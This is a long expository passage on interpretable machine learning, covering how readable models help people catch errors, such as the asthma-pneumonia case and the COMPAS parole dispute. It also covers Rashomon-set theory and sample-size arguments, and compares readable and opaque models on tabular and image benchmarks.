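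Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. Suppose that 20% of these patients would die with ordinary care but only 5% die with intensive care, while 10% of other pneumonia patients die. A model trained on the hospitals' records would predict half the risk of death for patients with asthma. It would also pass the usual accuracy test on records it wasn't trained on, because the patients with asthma in those records received intensive care too. The model would start to harm patients only when a hospital used it to send people with asthma home.

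The project's researchers decided against using the neural network. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not tell what similar patterns the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on data from about 14,000 patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each factor and for some pairs of factors. It learned the same effect of asthma, but an expert could see this on a graph and remove or redraw the curve.

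The discovery required both a readable model and a doctor who knew how hospitals treat asthma. Similarly, the power company's staff had to know about cables to question Rudin's manhole model. One such discovery can correct every later prediction, not just the single recommendation that an operator overrules.

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations. They found that most explanations in use served engineers who were debugging a model, and that few reached the people affected by the model's decisions.

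### Errors caught in use

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught errors in a statistical tool's risk scores, though the tool gave them hardly any explanation. The screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate, and the tool shows them a score from 1 to 20. For a time, a software fault gave the tool wrong values for some of its inputs, which made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when it showed a wrong one, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

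The screeners saw the score but not the reasons for it. They had other information, including the caller's account and the family's records, and could notice when a score didn't fit it. This is strong evidence that people can catch a real system's errors at work. It also suggests that independent information about a case may matter more than an explanation of the model's reasoning. The study can't show whether reasons would have helped the screeners catch more errors. It also measured errors against the score the tool was meant to give, which could be a poor guide to whether a child was in danger.

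Radiologists in a large US hospital had independent information too, the scans themselves, but most made little use of the AI. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed three departments that used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate children's bone age, respectively. The tools gave results without the reasoning behind them, and radiologists became less certain when a result contradicted their own reading. Only the lung specialists regularly used the AI's results in their judgements, taking time to investigate disagreements and relate the AI's findings to what they knew. The other two departments did not usually do this, and the AI contributed little to their final decisions.

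Opacity hindered the doctors here, though the lung specialists managed without explanations by doing extra work. The three departments used different tools for different tasks, so opacity may not be the only reason the other two disregarded the advice. Disregarding it shows poor oversight only if the advice was right.

By contrast, the 2HELPS2B score, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of seizures, is very easy to read. Some seizures show no outward signs, and doctors can detect them only by recording brain waves (an EEG), but hospitals can't monitor everyone for days. In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017), Struck, Ustun and colleagues used an algorithm to build a points score from the records of several thousand patients. A doctor adds one point for a past seizure, one for each of four EEG patterns,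 and two for a fifth pattern.

| Score | Estimated risk of a seizure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 50% |

Doctors can work this out at the bedside without a computer, and can check and adjust the total as the operator did with the pump's points score. A later study of new patients supported the estimates, and its researchers proposed an hour of monitoring for patients who score 0, 12 hours for a score of 1, and at least a day for the rest. These studies show that a readable score can predict well enough to guide care, but they did not test whether doctors notice when the score is wrong. A specialist still has to recognise the patterns in the EEG, and if she misreads one, the total will be wrong too.

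### Contesting a decision afterwards

The person affected by a decision often knows facts that the operator doesn't, but may have no way to use them. In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had an excellent record of rehabilitation but a high score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that he had found a mistake in one of the answers prison staff had entered about him. The company that makes COMPAS treats the weights in its formula as a trade secret, so he couldn't show how much the mistake had raised his score, and he couldn't persuade anyone to correct it. He went back to the board with the same score, argued for release despite it, and won parole in 2017.

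If COMPAS had been a published table of points, he could have worked out his score using the right answer. (Whether such a table can predict as well as COMPAS is a separate question.) He already knew about the mistake but needed a readable score to prove that it mattered. Even with that proof, someone would have had to be responsible for recalculating the score. His case shows how secrecy can block a challenge, but it is weaker evidence that openness would have made one succeed.

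### What professionals want to see

Many of the things professionals say they want from an AI system have little to do with single recommendations. Cai and colleagues (2019), in *"Hello AI"*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used an AI that grades prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted the kind of information about the AI that they would want about a new colleague, such as its strengths and weaknesses, how strict it tends to be, and what its designers had built it to do. Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten doctors and other staff in intensive care and emergency medicine. The interviewees wanted to know how certain the model was and which facts about the patient had driven a prediction, so that they could compare these facts with their own judgement.

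Allegheny County's screeners had similar complaints. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* that the screeners knew little about how the tool calculated its scores and had formed their own theories from experience. Some of the MIT Solve screeners whom Lane and colleagues interviewed after the experiment wanted to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Doing so would take more of their time, and it has had mixed results in laboratory experiments.

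People may also avoid explanations that would tell them something uncomfortable. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In another of Chan's experiments, participants undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate. Operators may therefore not ask for, or open, the explanations that would help them.

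### The limits of case reports

Selective reporting could explain some of the difference in how well developers' discoveries and operators' corrections are documented. People write up the cases that make a good story. The asthma rule became famous because it was dangerous and a doctor could explain it in a sentence. When experts review a readable model and approve a bad rule that seems sensible, there may be nothing to report. Developers can also publish a fault they found before release without admitting that it hurt anyone, whereas a hospital or court that describes an operator's mistake may face a lawsuit.

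Most cases also lack a comparison between operators who saw a system's reasoning and similar operators who didn't. Nobody knows how the Allegheny screeners would have treated the same calls if they had seen the reasons for each score, or how a parole board would have used a readable version of COMPAS. Hospitals that adopt a readable score may differ in many other ways from those that don't, which makes it hard to isolate the score's effect.

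The most serious gap in the evidence concerns errors that nobody notices. A plant's records may show that operators corrected 10 bad recommendations last year, but not whether the AI made 12 or 200. De-Arteaga and colleagues could tell the difference only because the software fault left inputs that they could correct and rerun. Ordinary errors seldom leave such a record, especially when the AI wrongly recommends rejecting something. If Solve turns away a promising project in the first round, the judges never see it, and Solve may never learn that the AI was wrong.

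## Theory: when a readable model should cost accuracy, and when it should save data

Even if a readable model helps its operators, it may be a bad choice if it makes many more mistakes than an opaque one. A simple argument suggests that a readable model can never be more accurate. Readable models are a subset of all models, so anyone who searches only among them may have to pass over the best one. If *H* is the set of all models under consideration and *R* is the readable ones among them, then

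lowest error in *H* ≤ lowest error in *R*.

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) starts from this inequality and shows why it is of little use for predicting a trained model's accuracy. Nobody can measure a model's error on all future cases, so training picks the model that does best on a limited set of examples. The more models there are to choose from, the more likely it is that a poor one fits those examples by luck. A trained model's error therefore has two parts. *Approximation error* is the error of the best model in the class, and *estimation error* is the extra error from picking a different one.

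The figures below are invented, but the extra error shrinks at a typical rate, with the square root of the number of examples.

| | Readable models only | All models |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best model in the class | 8% | 5% |
| Extra error after training on 500 examples | 2 points | 7 points |
| **Total with 500 examples** | **10%** | **12%** |
| Extra error after training on 50,000 examples | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |
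| **Total with 50,000 examples** | **8.2%** | **5.7%** |

Restricting the choice to readable models helps with 500 examples, makes no difference at about 1,400, and hurts with 50,000. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between readability and accuracy is possible, depending on how far the best readable model falls short and how much data there is.

A smaller class of models is not always better when data are scarce. Standard limits on estimation error shrink in proportion to √(*C*/*m*), where *m* is the number of examples and *C* is the capacity of the class, roughly the variety of patterns it can fit. If the class contains a nearly perfect model, the limit can shrink much faster, in proportion to *C*/*m*. Suppose an opaque class has a capacity of 100 and contains such a model, while a readable class has a capacity of 10 and does not. With 10,000 examples, and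 ignoring constants, the limit is 0.01 for the opaque class and about 0.03 for the readable one.

### Rudin's case against a necessary cost

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals for its explainable AI programme included a chart on which learning methods became less accurate as they became easier to explain. Rudin objects that the chart contained no data and its axes had no units. Drawing it from real data would require choosing which methods to compare, and comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would not be a fair test of how readability affects accuracy.

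She also objects to comparing methods on a fixed set of data. In practice, analysts train a model, notice something odd, repair the data and train again. In her manhole project in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, while understanding the models and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. Readability can therefore raise accuracy, but this doesn't show that the final model has to be readable. Analysts could use a readable model to repair the data and then train an opaque one on the result.

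Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate, which is a narrower claim than saying it never is. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of past arrests. She had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a completely opaque model, though this is the experience of one researcher who specialises in building readable ones.

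### Many models that are nearly as good

Rudin's explanation for why accurate readable models should exist relies on the *Rashomon set*. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a 1950 film in which four people describe the same crime differently. The set contains every model whose error on the training data is within a chosen tolerance *θ* of the lowest:

error of the model ≤ lowest error in *H* + *θ*.

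If the best model is wrong on 20% of the examples and *θ* is one percentage point, the set of accurate models includes every model with an error of 21% or less. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) uses this set to define the trade-off, which arises when the set contains no readable model.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. The easiest version of the argument treats the simple models as a random sample of all models. Suppose there are 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. The chance that 526 randomly chosen models include no good one is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for unlucky training data, 526 simple models are enough for a 99% guarantee. If only 0.1% of all models were good, the same guarantee would take 5,156 simple models.

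The three researchers acknowledge that, in practice, simple models are not a random sample. Their more realistic version needs two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, meaning one that makes similar predictions, and a small change in predictions must cause only a small change in the measured error. The good models then form a region that can be filled with non-overlapping balls, each wide enough to guarantee that it contains a simple model. The more balls fit in the region, the more models there must be that are both simple and accurate. Shallow decision trees can often serve as the simple models close to deeper trees.

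The result depends largely on the closeness condition. If every complex model had an extremely close simple neighbour, the best complex model's neighbour would be almost as accurate, even if there were few other good models. When simple models are more thinly spread, the size of the set of good models matters, because a larger set is more likely to contain a simple one.

Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to check, but they suggest an indirect sign. If several very different algorithms do about equally well on the same data, the set of good models is probably large, and it is worth looking for a readable one. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, found this pattern in credit records, where seven methods had accuracies between 70% and 74%.

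Those models reached similar accuracy, but one relied most on an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, and another on how much of the available credit the borrower had used. Even a faithful explanation of one model can therefore be a poor guide to why people default, since an equally accurate model might rely on different inputs. But users who distrust one input can also look for an equally good model that doesn't use it.

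### Why noisy data favour simple models

Outcomes such as whether a patient falls ill or a borrower defaults are partly random. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this randomness helps explain why simple models often do well.

Suppose a rule for predicting pump failure is wrong on 5% of cases, and then 20% of the recorded outcomes are flipped at random. The rule's measured error becomes

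0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23.

With 200 cases, chance typically moves the measured error by about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 before the noise. The noise also shrinks the differences between rules. A rule that was wrong on 7% of cases now has a measured error of 24.2%, so it looks only 1.2 points worse than the first rule instead of 2. So more rules fall within any given tolerance of the best, and it is harder to tell which is really better.

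An analyst who trains a complex model on noisy data will tend to fit the noise. She discovers this when she tests the model on held-back cases, and switches to a simpler class of model. Semenova and colleagues simulated this process with decision trees on four real datasets. As they added noise, the trees that did best on the held-back cases had fewer levels of questions.

The researchers then measured what share of the models in each class were nearly as good as the best one. On 14 datasets, this share fell as the maximum tree depth rose from one level to seven. An analyst who moves to a simpler class therefore finds a larger share of good models there, and one of them may be even simpler. In another experiment, the number of good trees generally rose as the researchers added noise.

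The share of good models in a simple class measures how many come close to the best model in that class, so a large share doesn't prove that the class is as accurate as a complex one. The evidence for equal accuracy comes from the test on held-out cases. Semenova and colleagues also say that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

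More data can also weaken the advantage. With 20,000 cases instead of 200, chance would move the measured error by only 0.3 points, and the analyst could again use a complex class of models. If the pattern behind the noise is complicated, readable models should then be less accurate again.

### Where the argument fails

The Rashomon set can be tiny if a complicated function determines the outcomes with no randomness. Rudin and colleagues point out that this is the usual situation when someone tries to imitate a trained network with a simple model, because the network's outputs contain no noise. A simple copy of a network may therefore be inaccurate even where a simple model trained on the original data would do well, which is another reason to be careful with post-hoc explanations that imitate a network. (Noise isn't the only source of large sets. Handwritten digits contain little noise,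 but they differ so clearly that almost any method can tell them apart.)

Some fixed functions are easier to imitate. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study when small decision trees built from simple rules can approximate a given function. They prove that if even a weak guarantee about the size of the trees holds, a fixed depth is enough for any desired accuracy and any mix of cases. A tree of that depth could still be too complex for a person to follow.

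Raw images and text don't meet the closeness condition. One pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a list of three rules about pixels is easy to read but far from a good image classifier. A large Rashomon set doesn't help if all its members are opaque. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares neural networks that differ only in random aspects of training, such as their starting weights. On easy images of digits and clothing, every network was nearly as good as the best, but this is no evidence that a readable model would be.

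Rudin agrees that short rules about pixels make no sense. For images, she proposes a different kind of readable model, a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training examples. Researchers can't tell from the Rashomon argument alone whether such networks are as accurate as opaque ones, so they have to measure it.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, make a bolder claim, that the trade-off is "an artefact of model design". Yet they begin by proving that a readable design can lose information. Write *Z* for the input, *C* for the readable concepts, *Y* for the true outcome and *Ŷ* for the prediction. If *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another, then

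*I*(*Y*; *Ŷ*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Z*).

Concepts can't contain more information about the outcome than the input they are computed from, and a prediction made only from those concepts can't contain more than they do. If a pump adviser's only concept is "worn bearing", it loses any information the vibration signal contains about a blocked filter.

Barbiero and colleagues recover the lost information by adding a second part, the *residual*, which can use anything in the input. They train the readable part separately so that the residual can't distort it. For the pump, the readable part might contribute 0.60 to a score and the residual another 0.30. The combined model can be as accurate as an opaque one, but the operator can't follow the residual, which supplies a third of this score. The design gives up some readability to recover accuracy, but it shows the operator how much.

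### How a restriction saves data

The same theory gives a reason to expect readable models to need fewer examples. Suppose a class *H* contains a finite number of rules, written |*H*|, and one of them is perfect. Training picks any rule that makes no mistakes on *m* randomly chosen examples. A bad rule, meaning one that is wrong on more than a share *ε* of all cases, gets through a single example with probability below 1 − *ε*. It gets through all *m* with probability below (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is at most e^(−*εm*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets through is below

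|*H*| × e^(−*εm*).

To keep this chance below *δ*, it is enough to have

*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*.

Consider rule lists like the one Rudin's example algorithm extracted from criminal records, but with each rule testing a single yes-or-no feature. With 100 features, each of the three rules has 100 possible conditions and two possible predictions, and the final "otherwise" line has two predictions. That gives (100 × 2)³ × 2, or 1.6 × 10⁷ lists. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence,

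*m* ≥ (16.6 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 390 examples.

The formula uses the logarithm of |*H*|, so adding features requires few extra examples. With 1,000 features instead of 100, there are a thousand times as many lists, but 530 examples are enough.

The assumption that a perfect rule exists matters a great deal. Without it, the best that training can promise is a list nearly as good as the best one in the class. The standard guarantee then requires

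*m* ≥ 2 (ln|*H*| + ln(2/*δ*)) / *ε*²,

which is about 16,000 examples to come within five percentage points of the best list. This creates a tension between the two arguments for readable models. Random outcomes make it more likely that a simple model can compete with a complex one, but they also rule out a perfect rule, and with it the guarantee of learning from 390 examples.

For a neural network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, |*H*| is 2^32,000,000. The first formula then gives about 440 million examples as enough, but in practice networks of that size learn to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images. A network can need far fewer examples than the formula gives because the formula allows for the worst rule that could fit them, while training often finds a much better one, as Dziugaite and colleagues note. The formula therefore can't show that networks need more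 data than rule lists, and the question has to be settled by experiments.

### Fewer examples, more computing

A readable form can reduce the data a system needs and still make training harder. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules that join three lists of conditions with "or". For instance, a system might recommend shutting down a pump if vibration is high and pressure is low, or if the bearing is hot and the oil is old, or if the motor current is unstable.

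With 100 yes-or-no features and the same targets for error and confidence, about 6,700 examples are enough to learn such a rule, if a perfect one exists. But no efficient algorithm can always find the rule in this form unless RP = NP, and most computer scientists believe these two classes of problems are different. An efficient algorithm can learn the rule if it is allowed to write it as a long list of conditions drawn from 8 million possible ones. That list is much harder to read, and the guarantee for it requires more than 100 million examples.

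This result describes the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Rudin reports that the algorithm behind the criminal-records rule found the best possible list for its data in under a minute. But *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that an algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took up to about 100 times as long as an ordinary one. Finding all the nearly best trees takes even more time and memory, although the approximate method in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cuts both by orders of magnitude. The extra time and memory are needed only during training.

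### Unreadable restrictions and wrong ones

The formula for *m* does not depend on whether a person can read the rules. If an engineer chose 16 million settings of a neural network before seeing any data, and one of them happened to be perfect, about 390 examples would again be enough, even though nobody could follow any of the networks. Dziugaite and colleagues stress that many of their conclusions apply to any restriction on the models, whether or not it makes them readable. A restriction saves data when it removes a great many wrong models and keeps a good one.

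Engineers often restrict a model in ways that don't make it more readable. Many image networks apply the same small filter across the whole picture, because a bird looks much the same wherever it appears. Linking every pixel of a 28 × 28 image to every point of an equally large layer requires 614,656 weights, while one shared 3 × 3 filter requires nine. A network built from many such filters is still opaque. Similarly, if the Tufts robot learns from fewer examples because its designers built in the structure of its task, the saving comes from that structure, whether or not anyone can read it.

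However, readability can help people choose the right restriction. An engineer who believes that more vibration never makes a pump safer can require that the model's risk estimate never fall as vibration rises. If she is wrong, a colleague can point to the requirement and dispute it, whereas a mistaken assumption in the design of a network is harder to notice.

More data can't correct the error caused by a wrong restriction. As the number of examples grows, the trained model's error approaches that of the best model in its class and goes no lower. In the invented figures above, the readable class's error would stay at 8% or more even with a billion examples. The pump's points score has no entry for a second delivery line, so it can't account for one until someone adds the entry, however many past failures are in the training data. Engineers can check for this problem by training a readable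 and an opaque model on increasing amounts of the same data. If the readable model stops improving while the opaque one continues, the restriction is probably wrong.

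## Accuracy comparisons on tables and images

Researchers can't tell from theory alone how much less accurate a readable model will be, so they train readable and opaque models on the same data and compare their errors on new cases. On tables, such as hospital records or loan applications, the best readable models are as accurate as the opaque ones for some kinds of data and much less accurate for others. On images, the accuracy gap is smallest for models that are readable only in their last step.

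### How readable models for tables work

The main readable models for tables are points scores, sparse decision trees and additive models. Points scores, like the ones for the pump and for seizures, use small whole numbers. This makes them somewhat less precise, because a condition that should add 1.4 points has to add either 1 or 2.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and each branch ends in a prediction, called a leaf. Ordinary algorithms pick the best first question, then the best next one, and never go back. They can miss a good tree this way. Suppose a pump overheats only when exactly one of its two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time. Neither valve predicts overheating by itself, so the algorithm has no reason to start with either. Algorithms for *optimal sparse trees* compare whole trees instead, and look for the one with the lowest value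 of

share of cases predicted wrongly + *λ* × number of leaves,

where *λ* is the price of an extra leaf. With *λ* = 0.01, a tree with 4 leaves and 20% errors scores 0.24. It beats a tree with 10 leaves and 17% errors, which scores 0.27.

An additive model has a separate curve for each input. If *p* is the probability of a failure, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + a few pair terms *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

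The left side is the logarithm of the odds of failure, *β*₀ is a starting value, and each *f* is a curve that anyone can plot. The pair terms cover inputs whose effects depend on each other. The best-known modern version is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which is close in form to the readable pneumonia model. For the vibrating pump, an EBM might give these invented values:

| Term | Contribution |
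|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 |
| Vibration, 8 mm/s | +2.4 |
| Bearing, 78 °C | −0.2 |
| Discharge pressure, 12% below normal | +0.9 |
| This vibration and this pressure together | +0.5 |
| **Total** | **0.6** |

The chance of failure is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 65%. If the operator knows that a second delivery line explains the low pressure, she can remove the two terms that involve pressure (assuming they are zero at normal pressure). The total then falls to −0.8, and the chance of failure falls to 31%.

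EBMs are usually compared with *boosted trees*, which are opaque models made by programs such as LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost. Boosted trees add up hundreds or thousands of small trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. An EBM also adds up small trees, but each tree can use only one input or one chosen pair, so all the trees that use only vibration combine into a single curve. This restriction mainly prevents an EBM from using combinations of three or more inputs, and comparing it with boosted trees roughly measures how much accuracy is lost as a result.

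*Tabular foundation models*, a newer rival, are large neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. They can then use the labelled rows of a new table to predict the labels of the other rows without further training.

### Results on tables

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, each with 500 to 250,000 training rows. It compared 16 kinds of model using Elo, the rating system for chess players. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of doing better on a given dataset. The scale is set so that a random forest, an older method that averages many decision trees, scores 1,000 with its default settings. The table shows some of the results after tuning and averaging several versions of each model.

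| Model | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

LightGBM's lead of 240 Elo points over the EBM means it should do better on about 80% of datasets. The averaging may also slightly overstate how well a readable EBM does, because a person would have to read several sets of curves rather than one. However, under Elo, even a lead in the third decimal place counts as a full win. The size of the gap varies between datasets.

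| What the models predict | Measure | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity credit | AUC | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Credit card default | AUC | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | AUC | 0.807 | 0.845 |
| Medical insurance costs | Typical error | 4,499 | 4,512 |
| Price of a diamond | Typical error | 612 | 519 |
| Noise from a wing section | Typical error | 1.94 | 1.45 |
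| A measure of protein structure | Typical error | 4.23 | 3.38 |

(AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better. The typical error is the root mean square error, so lower is better.)

The EBM does as well as boosted trees at predicting who will repay a loan or has diabetes. Its errors are about 33% larger than theirs for wing noise and 25% larger for protein structure, where the outcome depends on complicated physics. This fits Semenova and colleagues' argument that noisy outcomes favour simple models, but these eight datasets only illustrate the pattern, and the coupon dataset doesn't fit it well. Human behaviour is noisy, but whether a driver wants a coupon probably depends on a combination of the shop, the time, the passengers and the route, which separate curves can't capture.

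Foundation models have raised the standard since 2025. An October 2026 ranking in *Thinking in Depth* (2026) gives a model called TabFM 1,883 points on the same 51 datasets and LightGBM 1,483, which means odds of 10 to 1 in TabFM's favour. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its model leads TabFM by another 84 points, and that every method in TabArena's top ten is either a foundation model or a highly optimised automated machine-learning system. Adding TabFM's lead over LightGBM to LightGBM's lead over the EBM gives odds of about 40 to 1 against the EBM. This estimate is rough because a model's rating depends on which other models are in the ranking. For example, TabPFN-3 has 1,729 points in the October ranking but 1,626 in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which compares 99 methods.

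Even with such long odds, the difference in scores can be tiny. On the home-equity data, the best score in the 2025 benchmark was 0.801, compared with the EBM's 0.799. A heart-disease study, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), found a similarly small gap. The EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and the foundation model TabICL 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

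The size and structure of the data also matter. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets and found that open-source foundation models did well with up to 100,000 training rows. Tuned traditional methods beat them on larger datasets and on grouped data, where several rows belong together, as when a hospital has many records for each patient. These results favor boosted trees, but an EBM would still have to match their accuracy.

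*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared only readable methods, on 137 datasets where the answer is a number and 79 where it is yes or no. EBMs ranked first on the numeric datasets. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came close behind and did especially well on small datasets. It did less well on larger ones, probably because short formulas miss finer patterns. On the yes-or-no datasets, EBMs were only slightly ahead and most other methods were hard to tell apart, so a small tree may often do just as well as an EBM.

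Simple models can still be much less accurate than stronger ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compared two simple models with XGBoost on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms in every class. A single decision tree scored between 1.5 and 19 points below XGBoost, and logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight, scored between 1.5 and 62 points below. Because the gap varies so much, the only way to know how much accuracy a simple model loses on a particular table is to train a stronger model on the same table and compare the two.

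### Criminal records and credit

The standard test for predicting re-arrest uses records of about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, about 45% of whom were arrested again within two years. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS, the commercial program used in Glenn Rodríguez's parole case, was right about 65% of the time. A linear formula using only a defendant's age and number of earlier convictions was right about 67% of the time, and a more flexible model did no better. Rudin found that the three-line rule based on age, sex and prior offences makes about as many errors as COMPAS.

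Predicting that nobody would be arrested again would be right about 55% of the time, so each of these methods adds only 10 to 12 percentage points. There is little sign that the records contain a complicated pattern for an opaque model to find. This is a strong argument against using a secret formula for this decision, and also a reason not to rely heavily on a readable one, which would still be wrong about a third of the time.

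The credit data come from a competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. They cover about 10,000 loan applicants, and entrants had to predict whether each would repay from 23 facts about their credit history. In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models*, Rudin compares her team's readable entry with the best opaque models and with the winner.

| Model | Accuracy |
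|---|---|
| Rudin's two-layer additive model | 73.8% |
| Boosted trees, the most accurate opaque model | 73% |
| IBM's six-question model (first prize) | 71.8% |

Rudin's team grouped the 23 facts into ten subscales, each with its own small additive model, and a final model combines the ten results. A loan officer can therefore see which part of an applicant's history raised the risk and then examine that part to see why. The readable model's lead of 0.8 points over boosted trees is too small to show that it is better. If the test set had 2,000 applicants, chance would typically move each accuracy by about one point. But making the model readable did not noticeably reduce accuracy here. Simplifying further, to six questions, may have reduced it by about two points.

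Rudin concludes that most methods are equally accurate on tables, even when the model is sparse. This holds for these two cases and for the diabetes and heart-disease data, but not for tables in general. The EBM's errors on wing noise and protein structure are much larger than those of boosted trees, and the best foundation models have since made that gap larger.

### Images

Rules about single pixels make no sense, so readable image models use larger features, such as the named concepts of a concept bottleneck model. Pang Wei Koh and others published the original experiment with these models in 2020. The task was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

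| Model | Accuracy, approximately |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.5% |
| Bottleneck with both parts trained together | 80% |
| Bottleneck with the parts trained separately | 76% |

Training the two parts separately, which reduces leakage, more than doubled the loss of accuracy. The extra labeling was a bigger drawback than the lost accuracy, because somebody had to record the birds' features as well as their species. For medical images, that person would have to be a specialist.

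The prototype models that Rudin proposes for images don't need concept labels in their basic form. They add up the similarities between patches of a new picture and stored patches from training pictures. A bird might count as a cardinal because its head resembles the head of one cardinal in the training set. ProtoPNet, the best-known version, was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks on bird species in its developers' 2019 tests. Rudin describes a later version for mammograms that first classifies the edges of a lesion and then uses the result to predict whether the lesion is malignant. She maintains that readable networks can match opaque ones on images too. The bird results are close to that, though a loss of up to 3.5 points would matter in cancer screening.

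Recent concept models find concepts automatically, which avoids the cost of labelling them. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large opaque network that turns a picture into numbers, and leaves its weights unchanged. A second network breaks these numbers into 8,192 recurring patterns, which are the candidate concepts. The researchers also train an ordinary opaque classifier on the large network's output as a teacher for the readable model.

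The readable model then gains one concept at a time. In each round, the method finds the pictures on which the readable model differs most from the teacher. It looks for parts of those pictures that the teacher uses and the readable model does not, and adds the pattern that best accounts for the remaining difference. In one round, it added a toothed chain, which helped the model recognise chainsaws. The finished model predicts the class from a weighted sum of the chosen concepts, and an automated system names each concept.

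| Pictures | Concepts used | Accuracy compared with the opaque teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 easily distinguished classes | 34 | +0.3 points |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 |
| 15 types of machine | 110 | +0.3 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 166 | +1.1 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 |

On average, the readable model was 0.4 points less accurate than the teacher. But both use the same large network, so the comparison doesn't show how either would do against the best network trained end to end on the same task. The result on skin lesions also depended on adapting the patterns to medical images. With patterns learned only from general images, the readable model was 12.4 points behind.

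Stammer and colleagues also tried concepts that are either present or absent, which leaves less room for leakage. On the dog breeds, this version needed 89 concepts instead of 37 and slightly outperformed the teacher. On flowers it needed about twice as many concepts, and on skin lesions it trailed the teacher by 4.6 points instead of 2.2.

These models are only partly readable, like the pump's concept bottleneck. An operator can remove "toothed chain" from the sum for "chainsaw" and recalculate, but if the large network misclassified a bicycle chain as a saw, the weighted sum would include the error without showing it. ProtoPNet has the same weakness, because an opaque network determines which patches count as similar.

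The names can also be wrong. Stammer and colleagues found that a concept named "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet" also responded to what were probably chainsaw handles. They also warn that the readable model inherits the teacher's reliance on misleading cues. If the teacher recognises a disease from a ruler that doctors place beside suspicious moles, the method may select the ruler as a concept. A reviewer is more likely to notice this in a list of 34 concepts than in a list of 8,192.

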